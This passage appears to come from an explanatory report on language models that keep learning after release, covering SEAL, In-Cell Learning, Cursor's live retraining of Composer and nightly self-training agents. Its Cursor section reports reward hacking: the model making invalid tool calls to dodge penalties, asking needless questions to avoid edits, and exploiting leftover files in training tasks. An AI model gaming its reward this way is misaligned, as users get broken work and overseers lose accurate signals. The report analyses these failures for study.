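| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's notes, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
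| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's notes, after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

SEAL's notes led to higher scores than notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, though the difference was under a point with one passage. The outer loop added 7.3 points with one passage but only 2.8 with 200. With 200 passages, most of the improvement came from having the model write notes at all, which it could do even before it was trained to write good ones.

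Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on puzzles from ARC, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In each self-edit, the model chose from ready-made tools, such as rotating the examples or changing the step size. After the outer loop, 72.5% of self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20%. The evidence is limited because the test had only eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so 72.5% means 29 out of 40. The researchers had also picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and it solved all of them with settings designed by people.

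The researchers gave the model a series of passages, updated its weights after each one and tested it again on all the earlier passages. Its scores on the earlier ones gradually declined as the updates accumulated, though they didn't collapse. SEAL had no mechanism to prevent this forgetting, and remedies such as mixing in old material are used with the small models that companies retrain every night. Each trial of a self-edit also took 30 to 45 seconds, and the outer loop needed a set of questions with known answers for every passage, which users rarely supply when they upload a document.

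In the terms used here, SEAL does not learn during inference. The model generates a self-edit with its weights fixed, a training job then changes them, and the updated model answers. The authors suggest that a future model might update its weights while it reasons, but they didn't build one.

### In-Cell Learning: new weights, same file

SEAL's updates last, so the model in use is no longer the one that its developer tested. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu et al., 2026) partly addresses this problem for compressed models. A 4-bit model stores each weight as one of 16 codes, plus a scale shared by neighbouring weights, so many slightly different weights share the same code. If the available values were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, a stored 0.2 would cover everything between 0.15 and 0.25. The method trains the weight within this range, perhaps to 0.23, and keeps the difference of 0.03 in a separate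 file. Rounding the trained weights recovers the released file exactly, since 0.23 rounds back to 0.2.

The paper's subtitle describes language models that "update their own weights" without changing the shipped file. The claim that the file stays unchanged holds up fairly well. In the final experiments, which covered models of up to 8 billion parameters, rounding restored the original code for every weight that the method was meant to protect. An earlier run without periodic re-rounding had put one weight outside its range. However, users talk to a model that runs on the stored weights plus the differences, so it behaves differently from the original, and the authors accept that tests of the original don't carry over to it. An ordinary adapter, kept as a separate file, also leaves the original untouched. The stronger argument for the method is the authors' report that limiting the size of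 each change reduced forgetting, compared with such an adapter, in all sixteen runs they could compare.

The first half of the claim is weaker because people chose the facts and ran the training in the experiments. The paper describes self-directed updates only as a future possibility. The updates also had drawbacks. Over six tasks in sequence, the 8-billion-parameter model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on each earlier task, with the help of repeated practice on old material. But its score on a new task just after learning it fell from 0.761 for the first task to 0.376 for the last. Its performance on HellaSwag, a common-sense test unrelated to the new facts, dropped by 13.7 points over a full cycle.

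### What is left when the input ends

Only the test-time training models, such as Titans and HOPE, change their weights while computing an answer. SEAL and In-Cell Learning change weights in a separate training run, which an operator could carry out between answers or before release.

The changes that happen soonest also tend to disappear soonest. When a test-time training model moves on to an unrelated document, it normally restarts from the same initial fast weights. It loses what the first document taught it, such as that the deposit was 900 euros, along with any better way of reading contracts it may have picked up. *ATLAS* (2025), which presents a related memory design, prefers the name "test time memorization" to "test-time training" because typically no skill carries over once the memory has been cleared. *Nested Learning* likewise states that what a model acquires this way doesn't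 outlast its context. An operator could save the fast weights and reload them for the same user, much as assistants reload notes, but would then have to keep a separate state for every customer. By contrast, SEAL's adapters and In-Cell Learning's difference files can last indefinitely and reach as many users as the operator likes.

The text determines what a test-time training model stores, but the model has little control over how it learns. Researchers wrote the update rule, chose the error it reduces and set the size of the memory. Training before release then set the slow weights that produce the keys and, in Titans, the rates of learning and forgetting. A Titans model can store one sentence more strongly than another, but it can't replace a poor method of remembering with a different one. HOPE can adjust more of its method, within limits its designers fixed. SEAL has the most control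 because the model writes the material it learns from, though people still supply the passages, the questions and the measure of success.

There is some evidence that self-modification can produce a better learner. When the researchers stopped HOPE from changing how it forms values as it reads, its average accuracy on reasoning tests fell from 58.1% to 55.1%. But the benefit starts over with each input, so it can't compound from one to the next. SEAL's outer loop lastingly improves how well the model teaches itself, which is nearer to what Good had in mind. That loop ran in a laboratory with an answer key, and its further gains were already getting smaller after two rounds.

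## Cursor's coding model, retrained on its users every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents built in, retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and can deploy a new version every five hours. Composer's weights stay fixed while it works on a request, unlike a Titans model, which changes some of its weights as it reads and loses the changes when the text ends. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described the method in March 2026. They all work at Cursor, and almost all the public evidence about the method comes from the company.

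Composer reads files, edits them and runs commands in a programmer's project. Like other coding models, it gets most of its reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. A simulation can copy a programmer's computer quite closely, but the programmer is much harder to copy because she writes vague requests, changes her mind and has opinions about style. Training on real sessions avoids this problem because nobody has to simulate the user.

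### One cycle, step by step

1. Cursor serves a checkpoint of Composer to users through Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them.
2. The editor records how people respond to the model's work, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
3. Software converts the responses into rewards.
4. A training job uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights, which gives a new checkpoint.
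5. Cursor tests the new checkpoint for significant regressions, meaning things it now does clearly worse.
6. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one and the next cycle begins.

If a programmer asks Composer to fix a login page at nine in the morning, then deletes the edit because she dislikes it, she is still using the same weights at half past nine. By mid-afternoon, she and everyone else who gets Composer through Auto may have a version that is very slightly less likely to make such an edit. The CodeBot example at the start of this report works the same way, but over a working week instead of five hours.

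The switch to new weights is a distinct event. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which runs inference for Cursor's training, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that servers pause for perhaps 30 seconds to load an update. He was talking about simulated training, but Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in the same interview that Cursor uses the same technology for live updates.

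Cursor chooses to test each update before release, though the learning method would work without this step. It could save time by sending every update straight to users, or take longer and have a person approve each one. Jackson and colleagues run the tests because an update may turn out worse in ways nobody expected. One of the tests is CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. According to the company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks, and the median request is only 390 characters long.

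A gate like this catches sudden damage better than slow drift. If it compared each checkpoint only with the previous one and allowed drops of up to 1%, the model could lose about 18% of its score in 20 cycles, or roughly four days, without failing a check. Jackson and colleagues don't give their threshold or say which earlier version they compare against.

### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit as she types and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

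0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training pushes Tab to show a suggestion when its chance of being accepted is higher than that, and to show nothing otherwise. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

To turn rewards into new weights, Cursor uses a policy gradient. In simplified form, each recorded action changes the weights by

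η × R × (slope of log π(a|s))

Here s is the state of the code, a is the model's action, π(a|s) is the probability that the model takes action a in state s, R is the reward and η is the step size. Moving the weights along the slope makes the action more likely, so a positive reward makes the model more likely to repeat the action and a negative one makes it less likely. Averaged over many actions, these changes point towards a higher expected reward, but only if the actions came from the version of the model that Cursor is training.

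To see why, suppose that version A of Composer rewrites a whole file in 10% of sessions where users wanted a small fix, and they object. After an update, version B does this in only 1% of such sessions. If Cursor kept training on A's sessions, 10% of them would still contain objections, and each step would further discourage rewriting even though the model now rarely does it unprompted, perhaps until it stopped rewriting files that needed it. A's sessions also contain no reactions to any new mistakes B makes, so Cursor has to release B to users to find them. Researchers call data from the current version "on-policy", and Jackson and colleagues value the short cycle because it keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy.

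Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both models faced the same amount of typing, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Tab seems to have learned mainly when to show nothing. That helps users who are trying to concentrate, but it isn't evidence that the model got much better at predicting code.

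### Why the signal needs large batches

One user's reaction is weak evidence. A programmer may delete a good edit because her plans have changed, or keep a bad one because she hasn't noticed the bug. Suppose users keep 80% of one version's edits and 81% of another's. With 1,000 edits from each, chance typically moves the measured difference by about 1.8 percentage points, enough to hide the real one. With a million from each, chance moves it by about 0.06 points. Training is harder than this comparison because it also requires working out which of the model's many behaviors caused the reactions.

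Dzhulgakov explains that simulations give a clearer signal because the model can attempt the same task 16 or even 128 times. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the training program can compare them with the four that failed. A real user normally sees one answer, so her complaint doesn't show whether she would have preferred a different one.

Cassano calls live training "pretty inefficient" at present. Each step has to be very large, and expensive processors sit idle for long periods because the data must come from the current version of the model. In simulated training, Cursor keeps them running by accepting slightly outdated data. Live training also can't produce a good model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and without users there is no feedback. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation first.

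### What the A/B test measured

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different groups of users (an A/B test). The company reports that, with the improved version, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

This is reasonable evidence that live reactions can improve a product that already works. But the figures are the company's own, and Jackson and colleagues give no margin of error or number of users. They also don't say whether the 2.28% is relative to the old rate or in percentage points. Most importantly, they don't say how many five-hour cycles Composer took to improve by that much. If it took 20, edits became about 0.1% more likely to persist per cycle, and if it took 100, about 0.02%.

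None of the three measures captures general ability. An edit can persist because it is correct, because it is small and safe, or because nobody has looked at it closely. Users could be complaining less because the code is better or because the model's tone is more agreeable. Latency fell the most, but a model can respond sooner by doing less.

CursorBench is a better guide to ability, at least in programming. Composer 1.5 scored 44.2% on it and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. In the technical report, Cursor's researchers say they built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and attribute its performance to further training on code and large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. We can't convert the A/B figures to CursorBench scores, but nothing Cursor has published suggests that live training produced a gain that large.

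### Two loopholes in the reward

Both reward hacks that Jackson and colleagues describe let the model avoid a bad score by avoiding the work. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task only 20% of the time. A genuine attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while an invalid call brings no penalty. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

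The model needn't have planned this, though Jackson and colleagues write that it did so "deliberately". Each penalty for a failed attempt makes similar attempts less likely. Since the probabilities of all the model's possible actions add up to 1, something else has to become more likely, and broken calls were the one kind of failure that training never penalised. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call also scores −1, a genuine attempt is worth making again. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem.

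In the second hack, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of its reward came from its edits, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. This hack was subtler because Cursor wants Composer to ask such questions when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to avoid risky edits persisted however rarely Composer edited anything, and the editing rate would have dropped steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor's staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

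Tab's simplified reward deliberately includes a similar incentive. Showing nothing earns 0, so Tab learns to hold back when a suggestion would probably be wrong, and the programmer keeps typing. But someone who has asked Composer to fix a bug eventually needs an edit. Engineers had to know what each product was for to see that holding back was useful in Tab and harmful in Composer, because they couldn't work this out from the reward score alone.

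### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can learn to exploit any part of the system, from how Cursor collects data to the code that calculates the reward. But they argue that cheating is also "harder for the model to get away with". A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

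Both hacks arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted. Users' annoyance couldn't correct the first hack, because Cursor was throwing away the examples in which it happened. It evidently didn't correct the second either, since Cursor had to change the reward function to stop the decline. Meanwhile, customers received the broken calls and needless questions.

Developers can sometimes catch cheating in a simulation, too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and recovered part of the deleted code's definition from it. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools, much as it caught the clarifying questions.

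A weaker version of the claim seems right to me only in part, because live use removes some opportunities to cheat and leaves others.

When a programmer asks for a new feature, there is no deleted copy for the model to find. Cassano also reports that models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks that earn rewards there, which can't happen when the sessions are real. Live use also gives engineers more evidence to check the reward against, such as editing rates and complaints. But somebody still has to do the checking, and it won't help much against a hack that users enjoy, such as flattery.

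### What Cursor did next

In his interview a few weeks after Composer 2's release in March 2026, Cassano said Cursor was shipping a new version from live training every few hours. Composer 2.5 followed on 18 May, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Cursor credited the new model's gains to harder simulated environments, 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, and a method that inserts a hint at the point where the model went wrong. The announcement doesn't mention real-time RL.

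By then Cursor was working with SpaceX, which completed its purchase of the company in August (Cursor, 2026). The models they have trained together also learn from Cursor's users, but apparently more slowly. Grok 4.5, released in July, was trained before release on data that included trillions of tokens from real interactions between developers and agents, according to Cursor's *Presentamos Grok 4.5*. For Grok 4.6, the developers had Grok 4.5 generate new training examples and filtered out the bad ones, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*. Neither account describes a live retraining cycle.

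Cursor may be phasing out Composer. By November 2026, its website no longer listed Composer in the menu of models, and at the end of that month SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported. Companies don't disclose every training method, so this doesn't prove that live training has stopped.

Longer tasks may be one reason for its lower profile. In March, Composer usually got feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which suits a five-hour cycle. An agent that works alone for six hours can't get feedback on its result within that cycle. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on such tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user judges a complete outcome. Cassano expects Cursor will have to lengthen the cycle. The newer models are moving toward longer tasks. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.7 の紹介*, the reinforcement learning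 for Grok 4.7 gave more weight to problems that take many hours.

### The four questions

Composer changes between answers, because inference and training remain separate steps even when they alternate several times a day.

Cursor comes closest to changing a model's weights during inference before the model is released. In Composer 2's simulated training, the servers can load new weights while the model is partway through a task, so it may finish with different weights from those it started with. But a separate training job calculates the update without using the unfinished task.

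An update reaches everyone who gets that version of Composer, and the next checkpoint builds on it. When a programmer deletes an edit the model made, that can therefore affect strangers, which a note in her own assistant's memory normally can't. But the changes may not carry over to a new model. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, so it didn't inherit the weights from Composer 1.5's live training, though Cursor could have reused the data.

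Cursor's engineers direct almost all of the training. They choose which user reactions to count, write the reward function and set the tests. Users supply the reactions, mostly without intending to teach the model anything. Composer affects its own training only through the behaviour that users react to, and the broken tool calls show that this influence can have very bad results.

Nobody has measured whether live training speeds up later improvement, but any effect is probably small. Cursor's engineers use their own product, so a better Composer may help them build its successor a little sooner. But a model whose edits stay in the code slightly more often doesn't make users respond faster or shorten the tests in each training cycle. The engineers made the known improvements to the learning process, such as counting broken tool calls as failures.

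## Small models fine-tuned each night on their users' reactions

A written reply can give a model more information than the single reward score that Cursor derives from each reaction. If a user types "I only wanted the time", her reply shows which part of the answer was wrong. A small model on her phone could in principle learn from that overnight, without waiting for thousands of other users to make the same complaint. Researchers have found workable ways to turn such replies into weight changes. Choosing which replies a model should learn from is harder, because people often thank an assistant even when it has failed them.

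### From a reply to a weight update

A model often answers better once it has seen the user's complaint. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train the model to answer that way before the complaint arrives. Suppose a user pastes in a train timetable and asks for the time of the last train to Leeds, and nothing else. The model answers "23:05, so you have plenty of time." She replies that she only wanted the time. The method then works like this:

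1. The software records how probable the model found each token of its answer. Say the figure was 0.5 for "23:05" and 0.4 for the comma after it.
2. It adds her reply to the original prompt, labelled as a future message, and runs the same model over the same answer again. The model doesn't write anything new. It only gives new probabilities for the old tokens, perhaps 0.9 for "23:05" and 0.04 for the comma.
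3. For each token, the software subtracts the logarithm of the old probability from the logarithm of the new one. This gives about +0.59 for the time and −2.30 for the comma.
4. A policy-gradient step, the same kind that Cursor uses, treats these numbers as rewards. It makes the time more likely and the comma, which opened the unwanted remark, much less likely.

In symbols, the reward for token i is

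A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

where x is the conversation so far, o is the user's reply, y_i is the token and y_<i stands for the tokens before it. The researchers call this self-distillation. Distillation means training one model to imitate another, and here the model imitates itself with the benefit of hindsight. Under idealised assumptions about how people reply and how the model interprets them, the total over an answer equals the user's own unstated reward for it, minus a normalising term.

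Kleine Buening and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on about 14,000 real conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, chosen because they contained feedback. The model then won 51.9% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality, up from 49.3%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, it rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The 4-billion-parameter version gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on maths and coding. With unfiltered conversations, the larger model's gains on the two tests roughly halved. The researchers also trained the smaller model to copy the logged answers and ignore the users' replies. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9% to 18.9%, so the gains can't have come from imitating GPT.

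That was an ordinary training run on old logs, but a second set of experiments comes closer to learning during use. Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a simulated user who liked them short, casual and easy for beginners, and its weights changed as the user replied. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred its summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

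Fifty exchanges is far fewer than Cursor's batches contain, but it is enough here partly because every reply gives a signal for every token, and partly because this user wants the same thing each time. Another language model played the user and also judged the summaries. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a well-meant reply from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. Sincere thanks for a wrong answer would push the model in the wrong direction just as easily.

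*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the record of a whole attempt instead of a single reply. The model writes general lessons from its transcripts, and a training job then adjusts its weights until it behaves without the lessons as it did with them in its context. The updated model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats. The tests used two small puzzle games whose rules the model had to discover, with no human users. On Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 7.5% of puzzles unaided, 18.2% with its lessons in the context and 21.4% after training on them. Training therefore did slightly better than notes, a comparison the banking experiment lacked, though this was a toy problem. Lessons also transferred between models less well than in the banking experiment. On the other game, a 1.7-billion-parameter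 model reached 31.1% after training on its own lessons but only 22.7% with those of a larger model.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each user's reply into parts before training on it. Suppose a user asks for a contract summary of under 100 words and gets 150. The user replies that it is too long, says a table would be nice, and asks about the weather in Leeds. The complaint about length is a "Fix", because every correct answer had to meet the limit, and one adapter learns to do so by default. The table is a "Spec", an optional refinement. A second adapter learns when such refinements are worth adding and otherwise leaves the answer alone. The weather question is a "Null", and neither adapter learns from it. On a benchmark with simulated users, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 49.2 to 55.9, compared with 49.6 for Kleine Buening and colleagues'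 method. The researchers also had a language model check whether the feedback was relevant, specific and possible to act on. It rated the feedback fully usable in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of those from real users, so results with simulated users probably overstate how well all these methods work.

### An agent that trains every night

These experiments covered a few rounds of learning at most. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied what happens when a model trains on its own work every night for weeks or months. It used the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which is small enough for a phone, and added the 1.7-billion-parameter version in one experiment. Training updated only an adapter and left the model's original weights fixed.

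Most of the experiments used WebShop, a simulated online shop, which Kongsilp cut down to 1,000 products. Each day the agent worked through 30 requests, such as men's loafers in size 6.5 for under 60 dollars, and a simulated user reacted to each result. A judge then picked the attempts worth learning from, and overnight a training job adjusted the adapter to make the actions in those attempts more likely. In most runs, the agent took an exam each morning on 50 requests it never trained on, scored from 0 to 100 by how well its purchases matched the requests. Kongsilp calls each run a life and ran 127 of them, mostly for 14 days but some for a year.

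The experiments compared five judges:

| Judge | What decides whether an attempt becomes a lesson |
|---|---|
| Oracle | The benchmark's own score, which no deployed system would have |
| Stated verdict | A fixed rule based on the type of reaction the simulated user chose to give, so it never misreads one |
| Self | The agent, reviewing its own steps and purchase |
| Both | The agent, reviewing the same things plus the user's words |
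| Sense | A separate model with fixed weights that sees the request and the user's reaction, but not what the agent did |

With the oracle, the agent's exam score rose from about 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. Nearly all of this improvement came from completing more purchases. The untrained agent bought something in only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps, compared with 99% after 14 days with the oracle. The products it chose matched the requests no better than before. In the lives that Kongsilp describes as "collapsed", the agent had more or less stopped buying anything.

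### What happened when the agent judged itself

Agents that judged their own work learned almost as fast as those with the oracle, then lost most of what they had gained. The average exam score of the "self" lives was 55 on day 7 and 27 on day 14. Hearing the user's words didn't help, and the "both" lives fell from 45 to 23. Kongsilp let five more "both" lives continue for a year to see if they would recover. They peaked at 52 around day 6, had returned to their starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5 on average, with three of the five at 0. One life with the oracle stayed between 55 and 64 after the first two weeks.

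An adapter that overwrites its earlier learning could produce this pattern. Kongsilp therefore tried four designs, including one whose learning rate halved every four days and one that froze old adapters and added new ones, but the decline occurred in all four.

More likely, the agents decayed because they accepted too many of their own failures as successes. These failures made up 17–47% of their lessons. If an agent leaves the shop without the loafers and judges this a success, the night's training makes leaving more likely. But Kongsilp hasn't shown that this caused the decay. Among the self-judging lives, those that accepted more failures did only slightly worse. The self-judging lives also differed from the oracle lives in their training, because every judge except the oracle gave the agent a second try at failed tasks and trained it on the difference between the two tries.

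### Three attempts at reading the user

The judge, which Kongsilp calls a sense, is a second copy of the small model, trained beforehand to interpret reactions. Because its weights are separate and fixed, the agent can't make it more lenient. The judge scores a reaction 100 or 80 if the user seems satisfied, 20 or 0 if not, and gives no score if the reaction is unclear. Kongsilp built three versions, each to correct a weakness in the previous one.

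Version 1 learned from about 40,000 reactions in real chats, already labeled for satisfaction, and several thousand silent or vague replies. It worked fairly well with a simulated user who said plainly whether the purchase was right. After two weeks, the average exam score was 40, compared with 16 for "both" and 62 for the oracle, though five lives per judge are too few to be sure of the differences. But it overrated polite reactions. When Kongsilp tried it on a user who warmly thanked the assistant for trying and said she would look on her own, it gave the top score.

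For version 2, a much larger model labelled reactions from six public collections and wrote thousands of difficult ones, including sarcasm and polite disappointment. Kongsilp also made the simulated users behave more like people, and some of them gave up politely. In the loafers task, the agent bought nothing, and the user left with the words "thank you so much for trying to help me". Version 2 scored this 100, with 92% confidence. Three of the five lives fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. Each of those three agents had trained on one to three such farewells that night.

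Version 3 first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, compared with 15.8% for version 2. But it also missed more real approval, recognising 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%. Four of the five lives scored 53–60 after two weeks, close to the oracle's 63. The fifth dropped to 0 after learning from a single polite farewell on the first night.

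Then the four successful lives declined too, scoring between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had received only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for the oracle lives. Kongsilp doesn't think scarcity is an obvious explanation, because some lives in the earlier experiment had kept their gains for two weeks on even fewer lessons. Limiting an oracle to two lessons a day would test this, but nobody has done so yet.

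### When the customer can't see the result

The simulated customers in τ²-bench, which extends the customer-service tests used in the banking experiment, can't see the database that the agent is supposed to change, so they can't check the result the way a shopper can check whether the loafers are the right size. One customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights and thanked the agent warmly, mistakenly believing that it had completed the task. Version 3 interpreted the customer's reaction correctly and scored it 100.

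This happened often enough that 80% of the lessons were failures the customer had thanked the agent for. After 30 days, the 1.7-billion-parameter agent's success rate had fallen from 23% to 4%. The smaller agent's rate fell less, from 21% to 15%. Interpreting the customer's reactions more accurately wouldn't have fixed this, because her words couldn't reveal failures she didn't know about.

Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do as well as what they say. A customer who was happy on Monday because the agent seemed to have cancelled a flight may complain on Friday that it wasn't cancelled, and the agent could then learn from the earlier conversation. Cursor's measure of whether an edit stays in the code is likewise better evidence of success than a thank-you, though it takes longer to collect.

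### How strong is the evidence?

Kongsilp pooled the 14-day shopping lives in which the agent had learned anything (97 lives) and compared the share of failures among each life's lessons with its final exam score. Lives with a larger share of failures usually ended with lower scores. The Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.81, or −0.61 without the oracle lives, which had no failures.

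The relationship is partly circular, because an agent that has stopped buying can only supply failures to learn from. The first night is a fairer test, since every agent starts at about the same level. Of the 20 lives with one of the three readers, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended at 0–3. None of the other 13 collapsed, although one learned nothing and scored 6. An agent received at most six lessons on its first night, so one bad lesson could make up most of the training.

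These results come from a single-author preprint funded by the author's employer. The models are very small, all the users are simulated, and each condition usually had three to five lives. Version 3 also had an unfair advantage in the shop, because Kongsilp built it after seeing version 2 fail and its labelling instructions include an example almost identical to the farewell in the loafers task. The data and code are public, so others can repeat the work. A larger model may well judge itself better, and real users may be ruder, which would help here. It seems safer to use the experiments to understand how nightly learning can go wrong than to estimate how often it would.

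### Why new lessons damage old skills

The τ²-bench experiment also included lives with the oracle, in which every lesson was correct, but the larger agent still got worse overall. About three quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on telecom tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. The exams were small, but telecom scores fell in all six oracle lives. Kongsilp compares this to catastrophic forgetting.

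The taxi model from the start of this report shows how forgetting happens. Suppose rides cost 3 dollars a kilometre in city A and 2 in city B. The model uses a weight w for every ride and adds a second weight v to w only in city B. After training on city A, w is 3 and v is 0.

The developer then trains the model on city B alone. The model's rate there is w + v = 3, which is 1 dollar per kilometre too high. The slope of the error is the same for both weights, so each falls by 0.5. City B's rate is now correct, at 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, but city A's rate has also fallen, to 2.5. The model therefore estimates 25 dollars for a 10-kilometre ride in city A that costs 30. Weights of 3 and −1 would have suited both cities, but training didn't reach them because the new data had no rides from city A, where lowering w increases the error.

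Many of a language model's billions of weights serve several skills at once, so training on new material is likely to change some that older skills depend on. *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* derives the full course of the resulting forgetting over any sequence of tasks for deep linear networks, a simplified type that can be analysed exactly. Training on each task starts from the weights left by the previous one.

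Replay, the standard remedy, mixes old examples into the new training data. If the data included some rides from city A, lowering w would increase the error on those rides, and training would end at 3 and −1. But the operator has to keep the old data, which may be private, and use computing time to train on it every night. Replay also protects only the lessons still in the store. Kongsilp's shopping agent replayed its 150 most recent training examples, which covered about 40–50 distinct lessons, so older lessons dropped out. In the lives that collapsed, replay kept bringing back bad lessons.

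Another approach adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks. If the penalty applies to w but not v, the whole correction goes into v, and the model keeps its fare predictions for city A. This avoids storing old rides, but the software has to estimate how important each weight is. *Synaptic metaplasticity in binarized neural networks* describes a network designed to avoid that extra computation. Penalties also make a network harder to change as tasks accumulate. If the taxi model had no v, a penalty could only affect how the error was divided between the two cities.

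An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, but while it is switched on it can still disrupt what the model already did correctly. Suppose an adapter adds the same correction to the taxi model's rate for every ride. After training on city B, the correction is −1, and the model charges 2 in both cities. Removing the adapter restores the correct fare in city A but makes the fare in city B wrong again. Research that Kongsilp cites found that adapters forget less than full training but also learn less. Using a separate adapter for each skill would help, provided the system chooses the right one for each request.

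Dong and colleagues found that the model largely kept its score on an unrelated instruction-following test when it trained on its own answers, but its score fell when it trained on answers written with the lessons in view.

### Sutton's claim that forgetting is curable

Rich Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, thinks better algorithms will solve catastrophic forgetting. He calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with him and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at the start-up Oak Lab. He proposes that the network learn a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. He also proposes that the network keep replacing some of its units with fresh, random ones that it can use for new material.

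Separate step sizes would help the taxi model. If v's step size were nine times w's, training on city B would lower v by 0.9 and w by 0.1, and the rate in city A would be 2.9 instead of 2.5. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) found that IDBD, a method Sutton published in 1992, can learn different step sizes for different weights. In one test, some of the correct weights stayed constant while others kept flipping, and IDBD lowered the step sizes for the constant ones and kept them high for the rest. These were artificial problems, far smaller than training a language model.

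For the fresh units, Sutton cites a paper he co-wrote, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024). The team trained image-recognition networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart. Standard networks got up to 88% right on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse. The team's algorithm, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny share of little-used units at each step, and networks trained with it kept learning new tasks well.

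This is strong evidence about a different problem, loss of plasticity, which Dohare and colleagues define as a declining ability to learn new things. They distinguish it from catastrophic forgetting, which means forgetting things already learned. In another experiment, they kept training on the old classes so that forgetting wouldn't affect the result. They didn't test large language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much.

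Sutton may still be right. The taxi example has a solution that serves both cities, and a network with spare capacity may have one too. But this is still a research plan. In the interview, he describes combining the two methods well as work for the next couple of years, and Javed says developers would have to train a new model from scratch with them. Curing forgetting also wouldn't solve the problem of bad lessons, because the agent would remember those too, including the polite farewells.

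### The four questions

Kongsilp's agent changes overnight, between answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method can update the weights after each reply, so a model could change during a conversation. Even then, the user's message arrives after the answer is complete, and the weights stay fixed while the model writes its next answer.

An update lasts until later training overwrites it, and in Kongsilp's design it affects only one user's device. That limits the damage from a bad lesson, but it also means the agent can't benefit from what other users teach theirs. How long the improvement lasts depends on the judge. It lasted a year in the single long life with the oracle as judge, but only a week or two when the agent judged itself.

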